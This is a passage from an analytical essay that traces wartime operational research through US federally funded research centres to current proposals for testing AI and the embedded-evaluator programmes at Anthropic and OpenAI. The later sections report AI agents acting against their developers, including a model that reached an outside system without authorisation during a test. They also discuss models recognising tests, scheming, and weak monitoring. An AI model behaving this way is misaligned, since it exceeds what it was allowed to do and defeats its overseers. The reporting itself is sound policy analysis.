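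- Training and tactics improved gradually, and the Canadian groups that had most recently been through extra training played a small part in May's victory.
- The number of escorts rose sharply. An average convoy had 6.8 in the late winter and 7.9 in April and May, and a support group usually added about four more, for a total about 75 per cent higher than before.

Over roughly the same period, the German Atlantic fleet grew by only 11 per cent, from 167 boats to 186. Fisher concludes that numbers decided the battle.

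This explains the timing well, but it does not show that the other factors were unimportant, because an advantage that stayed the same could still have been necessary. In the fog around convoy ONS 5 in early May, lookouts on the U-boats could see little, and escorts with radar helped to sink several of the boats. Without radar, even a larger escort force would have achieved much less.

Fisher cites Blackett's finding about the density of escorts, which helps explain why the reinforcements worked. But Blackett's group did not produce the reinforcements, which came mostly from suspending the convoys to Arctic Russia and reducing the escorts for North Africa. Those decisions needed support from the highest political levels. At Casablanca in January, the Allied leaders had already made defeating the U-boats a top priority for their resources. Fisher thinks the Allies could have won in the autumn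 of 1942 by moving ships and aircraft from other duties. For example, the Royal Navy's four escort carriers did not help sink any U-boats on their other assignments between September 1942 and April 1943.

Even if the Allies were going to win in 1943 anyway, the scientists could still have affected when they won and how heavy their losses were. Lloyd and colleagues think years of gradual improvement had assured victory by then, though it could have been slower and less complete. Delay would have mattered because the planners at Casablanca wanted another 100 to 200 ships a month in the second half of the year to build up forces in Britain, and thought that cutting sinkings by a quarter might be enough.

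### Germany without operational research

According to the Air Ministry's history, the German armed forces had no equivalent of the operational research sections. It quotes Bernal's view that this contributed to their defeat, because they failed to find counters to Allied weapons and spent too much effort on weapons that analysis would have shown to be useless. The history attributes the lack of such sections to Nazi ideology, which it says made cooperation with scientists impossible. That goes too far, since German scientists developed radar, homing torpedoes and rockets for the regime. The history also calls Albert Speer the only adviser to Hitler with a scientific background, but Speer was an architect.

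Dennis Haslop argued in 2013 that Germany did have operational research. Lloyd and colleagues accept part of his case. He shows that German scientists tested torpedoes, decoys and camouflage and studied how to use them, but he found no analysis of how a whole pack should fight a convoy. German crews trained in the Baltic one boat at a time and had no equivalent of the Western Approaches Tactical Unit, which the Royal Navy set up in Liverpool in January 1942. Officers there played out convoy battles as war games, devised manoeuvres for the escorts and taught them to the crews. In one manoeuvre, called "Raspberry", the escorts converged on a U-boat that had slipped inside a convoy. The Tactical Unit was separate from Blackett's group, so Blackett's scientists do not deserve all the credit for Britain's tactical advantage.

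German mistakes suggest what an operational research section might have achieved. The U-boat command was slow to connect a captured 10-centimetre radar with its losses at sea, and scientists with access to both sets of records might have done it faster. But Dönitz found his most effective reply to the air patrols, keeping the boats submerged, without such a section. Comparing Germany with the Allies also cannot isolate the effect of operational research, because Germany was outbuilt in ships and aircraft as well. Lloyd and colleagues argue that salvo tactics would have sunk more ships and put the U-boats in much less danger, but they do not think these tactics could have won Germany the Battle of the Atlantic.

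### Did radar win the war?

According to a popular saying, the atomic bomb ended the war but radar won it. The best evidence is the Battle of Britain. Without warning of raids, Fighter Command would have had to keep patrols in the air all day. If 50 squadrons each flew two patrols of an hour and a half, an average of only ten would have been airborne at any moment of a 15-hour summer day, spread over the whole country. Radar let most squadrons wait on the ground and take off when a raid approached.

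But Germany also had radar. Technology's Stories describes two early German sets, the long-range Freya and the shorter-range Würzburg, and notes that the British commander's map table of 1940 looked much like the one from 1918. Britain's advantage came from connecting radar to an old and well-practised reporting system. The Air Ministry's history credits another part of that system, the interception technique from Biggin Hill, which it says "won the Battle of Britain". The same could be said of the radar, filter room, pilots or aircraft factories, since Fighter Command could not have managed without any one of them.

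Elsewhere radar's usefulness varied. Aircraft over the Bay of Biscay could hardly find U-boats at night without it, yet the convoys that suffered most in March 1943 had escorts with good sets. Radar let American bombers keep flying through the winter, but their bombs often missed by miles. On the Eastern Front, where Germany lost most of its soldiers, radar mattered far less than tanks, guns and infantry. The claim that radar won the war is true only in the sense that the Western Allies would have fought a longer war with heavier losses without it.

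### What can be measured

The scientists could measure local effects fairly well, such as the extra flying from one squadron or the distance between a bomb and its target. Linking these to the result of a campaign is much harder, partly because improvements multiply one another. If 5 per cent of attacks sink a U-boat, and a better depth setting and better aim would each double that rate, the two together raise it to 20 per cent. Whichever change comes first appears to add 5 percentage points and the other 10, so no measurement can divide the total gain of 15 points between them. Coastal Command's rise in lethality between 1941 and 1944 involved at least half a dozen such changes, some of them made by the Germans.

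Historians broadly agree that the wartime work used mostly simple methods, depended on close cooperation with officers, and improved how the Allies used weapons they already had. They disagree mainly about whether the gains were large enough to decide a campaign. In the Atlantic, the evidence indicates that the scientists probably helped the Allies win sooner and lose fewer ships, which is less than Budiansky's subtitle claims. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the size of either effect.

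## From wartime laboratories to federally funded research centres, and proposals for AI

The Rad Lab closed on 31 December 1945. Most of its physicists went back to universities, and DuBridge became president of the California Institute of Technology. MIT kept some of the staff and equipment and in 1946 opened the Research Laboratory of Electronics, which the armed services jointly paid for. Professors and students could work on basic questions there and publish the results. The new laboratory continued the Rad Lab's physics research, but it did not develop radar sets for military needs and bring them to production.

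The Air Force revived that kind of work after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949. George Valley, who had led the Rad Lab's bombing-radar group, chaired a committee on defending the United States against bombers, and in late 1950 the Air Force asked MIT to run an air defence laboratory. Work began in 1951 as Project Lincoln, and the name Lincoln Laboratory followed in 1952, which is probably why accounts of its founding date differ. Its first large project, SAGE, was a network of computers that combined reports from many radar stations into tracks of aircraft and directed fighters towards them. The filter room at Stanmore had combined radar reports into tracks by hand. In 1958 some of Lincoln's staff left to form a non-profit company, MITRE, which took over SAGE's engineering.

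After the war, the US Navy kept a smaller version of Philip Morse's group, which MIT ran under contract. In 1962 the Navy merged it into the new Center for Naval Analyses (CNA). CNA still posts analysts to fleet headquarters, which makes it the closest American descendant of the sections Blackett described.

RAND started further from the military users of its research. General Henry Arnold, the head of the Army Air Forces, wanted scientists to go on studying air warfare in peacetime, and Edward Bowles, the War Department's radar adviser, helped him arrange it. The first contract went to the Douglas Aircraft Company, which had a commercial interest in advice about which aircraft to buy. In 1948 RAND became an independent non-profit corporation. Its staff worked in California, far from any headquarters, and often studied weapons and strategy many years ahead. In Britain the armed services kept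 smaller operational research sections, staffed by civil servants.

### How a federally funded centre works

Lincoln Laboratory, CNA and RAND's Air Force centre are now all federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), privately run organisations that do long-term research for a government agency. Gallo (2026) counts 41 of them, sponsored by 12 agencies, in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, a report for Congress. They did over $31 billion of federally financed research and development in the 2024 fiscal year. Their share of all federally financed research and development rose from 5 per cent in 1953 to 17 per cent in 2024. MIT founded Lincoln Laboratory several years after the Second World War, though Gallo traces it to the war, and its subject and many of its early staff did come from wartime work.

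An agency that wants a new centre must show that neither its own staff nor ordinary contractors can meet the need as well. It must also have enough expertise to judge the centre's work. It then signs a sponsoring agreement with an operator, usually a university or a non-profit company, for up to five years at a time. The operator employs the staff, so many federal restrictions on pay and hiring do not apply.

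The government may let the centre see sensitive data, including suppliers' trade secrets, that an ordinary contractor would not see. In return, the centre must act in the public interest, avoid conflicts of interest and disclose its affairs to the sponsor. It may not use its access to compete with companies for federal research contracts, and it may work for other agencies only where companies cannot do the job. For example, a centre advising the Air Force on two rival missiles needs to see both makers' files, and neither maker would willingly share them if the centre might later bid against it. Harold Larnder's rule that a section's reports stayed inside its command rested on a similar bargain.

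| Centre | Operator | Main work | Federal research spending, fiscal 2024 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lincoln Laboratory | MIT | Developing technology | 1,361 |
| National Security Engineering Center | MITRE | Engineering of large systems | 1,432 |
| Software Engineering Institute | Carnegie Mellon University | Developing technology | 147 |
| Center for Naval Analyses | CNA | Analysis and advice | 100 |
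| Project Air Force | RAND | Analysis and advice | 48 |

Ten of the 41 centres mainly provide analysis and advice, and together they spent about $885 million, less than 3 per cent of the total. The wartime balance between designing equipment and studying its use has therefore survived. Basic research fell from 38 per cent of the centres' federally funded work in 2007 to 21 per cent in 2024.

### What critics say about the centres

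Congress has worried for decades about mission creep, in which a centre drifts into work that companies could do. Every year since 1993 it has forbidden the Defense Department to establish new FFRDCs. It also caps the number of staff-years the department may buy from existing ones. Defense officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, that demand far exceeded the cap, so some work had to wait for later years.

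Another complaint is that agencies renew agreements without inviting other bids. RAND has run Project Air Force since 1946, and one Energy Department laboratory has worked under the same contract since 1964. But competition has not clearly helped. The Energy Department now competes many of its contracts, and it concluded in 2009 that most new operators had performed no better than the old ones. The department has some interest in avoiding competitions, each of which took about 18 months of staff time and cost a bidder $3 million to $5 million. But its experience at Los Alamos supports its conclusion. In 2018 it chose a new operator there after safety failures, and the winning partnership included the University of California, which had been part of the previous operator.

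Oversight has been too weak in some places and too heavy in others. In 2022 GAO found that the Pentagon office in charge of the defence centres did not receive yearly information on their performance. Three think tanks complained in 2013 that hundreds of Energy Department officials were checking decisions that laboratory managers should have made. The agency was originally meant to set the goal and let the centre choose the method, which is close to how DuBridge wanted officers to deal with the Rad Lab. This arrangement works only if the sponsor can tell good research from bad.

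### The proposal for a National AI Laboratory

The Commerce Department houses CAISI, the government body that tests frontier models, and sponsors one small FFRDC, for cybersecurity. In *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group in Washington, proposes that the department sponsor a second, called NAIL. The Federation argues that no existing centre studies frontier models in the way Commerce needs. Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute work on AI for defence, and the Energy Department's laboratories mostly use it for scientific discovery.

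NAIL's researchers would develop measurements that predict how models behave in real use. They would look for security weaknesses, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off). They would test whether attackers could extract information about biological weapons from models, help write international standards, and advise on which models and chips need export controls. Some would do long-term research on how models work, while others would quickly assess newly released models.

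The Federation estimates that a prototype laboratory would employ dozens of researchers and support staff and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. It compares the full laboratory in size to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. The new laboratory's staff would include experienced researchers, developers, specialists in large computer systems, administrators and people who could deal with industry and other agencies.

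The main attraction of an FFRDC is that it may pay salaries above the federal cap. According to the Federation, people who join AI companies straight from a doctorate often receive twice the cap, and senior researchers five times the cap or more. The think tank IFP puts the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington at about $195,000, which implies roughly $390,000 for new doctorates and $975,000 or more for senior researchers. An FFRDC would need a large budget to match these salaries. The Software Engineering Institute's budget comes to about $186,000 per employee, including buildings and computers. At $390,000 each, 330 people would use up a $130 million budget before the laboratory bought any computing.

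The Federation answers that many researchers would accept lower pay for the freedom to publish and work on basic questions, and that some have already left companies for universities on much lower salaries. The Rad Lab's physicists also worked for pay tied to their university posts, but they joined because of a war in Europe, and their universities held their jobs for them. Freedom to publish would probably attract some excellent people to NAIL, but not enough to fill 700 posts at the Software Engineering Institute's pay rates.

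### Seventeen months against six weeks

Recent FFRDCs have taken about 18 months to set up after the first announcement. The sponsoring agency must publish at least three notices over 90 days, and a White House office must review the plan. Commerce would also have to choose an operator, write the sponsoring agreement and secure steady funding from Congress. When Commerce created its cybersecurity centre, it published the first notice on 22 April 2013 and awarded the contract to MITRE 520 days later, on 24 September 2014.

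The Rad Lab began research 43 days after American officials first saw the magnetron, and after 520 days it had about 500 people. It started this quickly because the NDRC picked MIT without a public competition and did not wait for a signed contract. Some of today's delay comes from rules meant to address complaints about uncompeted contracts, so an agency could not match the speed of 1940 without giving up some of the protection they provide.

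The notices take only three of the 17 months, and choosing an operator and negotiating the agreement probably take most of the rest. An agency with money and a clear plan might shorten those steps. But AI developers now release new models within weeks of each other, so if Commerce announced a laboratory today, it would open to test models that nobody has trained yet.

### CAISI in late 2026

CAISI could start sooner because it already exists, but its budget is small and its leadership has been unstable this year. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The Commerce Department hired a director in April and dismissed him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Arvind Raman, who runs CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology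 (NIST), became acting director (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). In August members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its test results.

The centre was also renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence after a presidential order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been made to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials there could soften findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president might bring the centre more money and attention. Both could happen, and as long as CAISI publishes nothing, outsiders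 cannot tell whether anyone has changed its findings.

IFP counts a further loan and puts CAISI's 2026 budget at about $15 million. It estimates that one technical employee costs $350,000 in total, so the budget would support about 43 of them with nothing left for computing. The White House asked Congress for $27 million for 2027. IFP thinks CAISI needs $84 million to do everything the administration's AI plan assigns to it.

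*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, another Federation of American Scientists memo, proposes enlarging CAISI inside the government. The larger body, "CAISI+", would test AI systems for dangerous abilities, study how to keep them reliable and under control, and warn the president directly in an emergency.

| Option | Yearly cost ($ million) | Staff | Time to start |
|---|---|---|---|
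| CAISI in fiscal 2026 | about 15, with the loan | at most about 43 at IFP's cost per head | running |
| CAISI as IFP would fund it | 84 | not given | not given |
| NAIL, prototype | a few tens | dozens | about 18 months |
| NAIL, full size | about 130 | about 700 | about 18 months |
| CAISI+ | 67 to 155, after 155 to 275 for setting up | 80 to 150 technical | over 18 months for full capacity |

Expanding the government's own centre would therefore take as long as founding a new one, although CAISI+ would keep working while it grew. Most of the delay in expanding it comes from hiring and from building a secure computing facility. An FFRDC would need a similar facility to hold companies' most valuable models.

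NAIL would also depend on CAISI. The rules require the sponsor to have enough expertise to judge an FFRDC's work, and the Federation names CAISI as the source of that expertise. CAISI, which has $10 million a year and no permanent director, would supervise a laboratory with perhaps ten times its budget. GAO has already criticised how larger departments supervise FFRDCs, so strengthening CAISI looks like a condition for NAIL rather than an alternative to it.

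### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. IFP reports that CISA, the agency responsible for protecting critical infrastructure, still had no access to it weeks later. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

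The order gave the Treasury, the Defense Department (through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA) 60 days to develop classified benchmarks of AI models' cyber abilities. They need only consult NIST. The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The scheme is voluntary, and the order says it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

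The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished its voluntary AI testing framework, but did not disclose the document, the tests or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still secret in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In October a new task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, was given 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, which would make its report due in early February 2027 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*).

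Classifying the benchmarks keeps developers from training models on the questions, and a public test of cyber-attack skills might teach attackers something. But it also means that nobody outside can check the tests. The benchmarks cover only cyber abilities, so a misaligned model that deceived its users but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats this as part of a wider shift in federal policy from AI safety to security against outside threats.

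### Existing centres as assessors

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), policy fellow Mingyan Liu proposes using existing FFRDCs to test AI models. Liu objects that the NSA helps write the benchmarks and decides which models meet them, so no independent expert would catch a mistake. Under the proposal, the agencies would still write the tests, but the Defense Department would assign the testing to Lincoln Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute, MITRE's security centre or a computing centre run by the Institute for Defense Analyses.

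The developer would give the chosen centre direct access to the model. The centre's staff would test the model on isolated computers, keep complete logs and report in classified form whether it exceeded each threshold, fell short or gave inconclusive results. The NSA's director would make the final decision. Federal agencies already buy cloud computing in a similar way, with outside assessors examining each service and officials deciding whether to accept the risk.

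The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), which reprints the proposal, gives a rough cost of $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year afterwards. The four centres together spent about $3 billion of federal research money in 2024, so the first-year cost would add 1 to 2.5 per cent. They have secure buildings, staff with security clearances and experience of classified cyber work. Using them would avoid the annual ban on new defence centres, and work could begin much sooner than at a new laboratory.

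But the yearly cap on staff-years would still apply. Demand already exceeds the cap, so the Defense Department would have to postpone other work unless Congress raised it. Assessors would also have to finish within 30 days, the longest period of early access the order provides.

The proposal makes the assessors independent of AI companies, which could not pay them, but much less independent of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors all four centres. A centre that told the NSA its benchmarks were poor would be criticising part of its own sponsor in a classified report. The British army's scientists in Normandy had no such tie to the air force whose claims they checked. A centre with a sponsor outside the Defense Department, such as NAIL, would be better placed to criticise the NSA's tests, though it would need security clearances to see them.

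### Access to the models

An FFRDC offers continuity that CAISI has lacked. CAISI has had three heads since April, while a five-year agreement with an outside operator could keep a research programme going through several changes of leadership in Washington. But the agreement does not protect the budget, because Congress votes on funding every year.

None of these proposals would give the government a frontier model of its own. The Federation of American Scientists puts the cost of building one from scratch at tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, which would consume most of NAIL's budget. NAIL's researchers would mainly study models that others had trained and build small ones for experiments. The Rad Lab was in a stronger position because its staff designed the radars they tested and could change the design when a test went badly. NAIL could tell a company that its model had a dangerous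 flaw, but would have to rely on the company to fix it.

Some tests require a model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how it behaves. Anyone who stole them could run the model without its developer's safeguards. The CAISI+ memo estimates that a cluster of 128 to 512 advanced processors would be enough for testing, compared with the 16,000 that Meta used to train one of its Llama models. But the cluster would have to withstand attacks by foreign governments, and according to the memo neither existing data centres nor AI companies' own systems are secure enough. Without such a facility, government researchers could not safely hold the weights and would have to test models through whatever access the companies allowed.

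That access is voluntary. According to the Congressional Research Service, earlier agreements let NIST examine major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release, but they did not cover every frontier developer or require anyone to publish the results. An FFRDC's special access would not solve this problem because it covers data that the government and its suppliers hold under contract, and would include an unreleased model only if the developer agreed. Developers have some reasons to cooperate, such as reputation and good relations with agencies that buy their products, but they have more reason to refuse when they expect a bad result or a delay in a close race.

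The government can act forcefully in a single case. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber abilities. A right to examine models routinely before release is a different power, and it would let officials find a problem before they had to suspend anything. The CAISI+ memo recommends that the White House study whether existing emergency laws could require companies to provide access, and report to Congress where new powers are necessary. If Congress created such a right, it could let CAISI use an FFRDC to do the testing. If the FFRDC were founded first, its experts would be better paid but would still need companies' permission to test their models.

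## Safety researchers inside AI companies

A developer's own safety staff already work on site with its unreleased models, unlike federal testers. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest developers, began letting outside evaluators into their offices as well.

In-house teams test new models for dangerous abilities, look for signs of deception, build software that monitors the company's own AI agents, and investigate incidents. Anthropic also regularly publishes assessments of the dangers its models pose. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that misaligned models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but two of its four risk ratings were worse than before, though neither went above "low". The misalignment rating rose from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is. The rating for known chemical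 and biological weapons worsened after Anthropic disclosed that a gap in one of its safety filters had gone unnoticed for eleven months. In-house staff can therefore get some unwelcome findings published.

But in-house teams depend on their employer to exist. In 2023 OpenAI founded a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI far more capable than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team and spread its members among other research groups, while Leike went to Anthropic to lead similar work. Dyson thought Blackett's advice carried weight because Blackett was in a position to resign, but Leike's resignation did not save his team. OpenAI continued its alignment research. Apollo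 Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists later joint projects on training models not to scheme, meaning not to work covertly against their developers.

### Why outsiders asked to come in

Outside groups used to see a model only shortly before its release. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions since GPT-4. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version is not enough. A misaligned model could do harm inside the company long before release, for example by tampering with its successor's training. Much of the danger depends on the company's monitors and procedures, which a test of the model does not reveal. Models can also sometimes recognise a test and behave differently during it.

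Apollo's example is a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It was one of several that year in which AI agents acted against their developers' intentions. The problem arose early in development, so no test of the finished model could have caught it. Blackett made a similar argument for placing scientists in headquarters, where the records were.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged the same on 12 September, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The two companies then offered quite different terms.

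### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Anthropic will instead let outsiders examine the information and publish reasoned conclusions.

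Anthropic gave six METR staff equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Akinai (2026) reports that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic gave up the right to veto their reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it may still require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

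OpenAI announced its arrangements on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, each with an agreed scope:

- Apollo Research will keep six people at OpenAI for four months to find out whether training encourages models to subvert control, and whether anyone would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.
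- Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will spend six weeks from early December checking how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training runs.

The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Apollo's agreement does not let OpenAI remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

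Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides any request for more access, though Transluce will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused. The team may examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, including its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), but may not publish results about internal-only models. This rule keeps evidence about dangers that arise before release out of the public report, although those dangers are the main reason for embedding evaluators. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete version.

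Transluce warns that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's pledge. He thinks the programme may satisfy a weaker promise in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories agreed to work with independent evaluators.

### Blackett's conditions

The wartime papers and practice suggest five conditions for useful advice from inside an organisation.

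| Condition | Wartime section | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sight of operational data | Signals, charts and combat reports | Internal tools and systems, nearly as the company's own risk team uses them | Selected models, data and records for each study |
| Direct line to the person who decides | Its head could see the commander | Interviews with staff, then published reports | Transluce can take disputes to executives and a board committee |
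| Freedom to choose problems | The commander decided, but scientists found many of the best questions | A broad role covering commitments, incidents and training | An agreed scope; METR sets its own priorities within one training run |
| Advice without command | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Circulation of unwelcome findings | Outside the command only with the commander's permission | No company veto; METR may disclose that Anthropic made redactions | Publication with redactions and possible delay |

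The evaluators have better terms on the last condition than the wartime scientists had under Larnder's rules, because METR can at least tell its readers that something is missing.

The evaluators have less influence over company decisions than in-house researchers do. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the programme may achieve little if its findings have little effect on development decisions. An evaluator whose report arrives after a decision is in the same position as the Coastal Command scientists who missed the meeting on the 600-pound bomb. In-house researchers can advise before a decision, but their employer controls what they publish.

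Goodfire most resembles an operational research section, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

### METR's review of the August Risk Report

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines Anthropic's argument that the risk from misaligned models was low in July. The reviewers published it on 20 October but had done the work under older terms. They saw only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it asked for no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

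Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They put much less weight on Anthropic's other arguments, that hidden, severe misalignment was very unlikely and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Because their reassurance rests mainly on the models' limited abilities, it weakens as models become more capable.

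Reading the internal version did change their view of one thing, Anthropic's monitoring. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think the monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but worried that the model might recognise Anthropic's alignment tests and noted minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed. METR said it was confident partly because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

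Neither organisation knew then that an early version of the same model had gained unauthorised access to a real outside system in January. This happened during a cybersecurity test that Anthropic believed had no internet connection, but a faulty set-up had left the connection open. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts in July and found three such incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed and found a fourth.

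Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found no other cases as serious. The January incident does not overturn METR's conclusion about catastrophe, because the model had been told it was in a simulation. But it shows that METR's evidence in March was incomplete. An outside request for records exposed the gap, which METR's staff had not found themselves.

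### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October, in its first study with much deeper access, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because faster progress leaves less time to find and correct faults in each model. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, or about half a person-year in all. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

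METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Its main measurement, an index of benchmark scores, gave a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI had caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. On that estimate, if the true speed-up is twofold, it would have been about 1.2 times without AI's contribution.

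In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. The public wording was defensible, but it sounded more reassuring than the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

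Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question, but other researchers could have debated it.

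A committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic to explain the redactions. White (2026), who heads the company's UK and Ireland office, replied on 4 December that Anthropic could not give the committee the full version. White acknowledged that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

Before the results came out, Ajeya Cotra of METR argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish enough for outside scientists to form their own views. Otherwise nobody can tell a rigorous evaluator from one that is too friendly to the company. The November study fell well short of this standard, because readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

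### Did safety findings change a release?

Few cases are public. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model although some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off. The testers had only an impression to offer, and the company gave more weight to favourable numbers from trials with users. The new version flattered people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days and later called the launch a mistake.

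The same month, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported that METR had found the testing period short compared with earlier models. OpenAI denied compromising on safety. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports could not have stopped a release either. Opus 4.6 had been public for weeks before METR completed its March review, and the October review described the situation as of July.

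Safety findings have had more visible effects on how companies train and monitor models. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety after the incidents of 2026. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents, and METR published the results in October. When they started, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs. OpenAI said that month that it now monitors all of those runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

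The companies slowed training after incidents had embarrassed them, so safety staff may have already been pushing for a change that managers accepted only then. The public record probably also understates the influence of in-house teams, since a company rarely announces that it cancelled or delayed a model on their advice.

### Who pays, and who can end the access

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR can restrain the companies it studies, arguing that it is too small, too close to the industry's staff and dependent on permission that Anthropic can withdraw. METR discloses that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works alongside some of them in a shared research centre. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to decline the audit.

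Money is less of a problem. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the autumn study, though it accepted free use of the company's models. In August METR reported that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI either, apart from computing, equipment and workspace.

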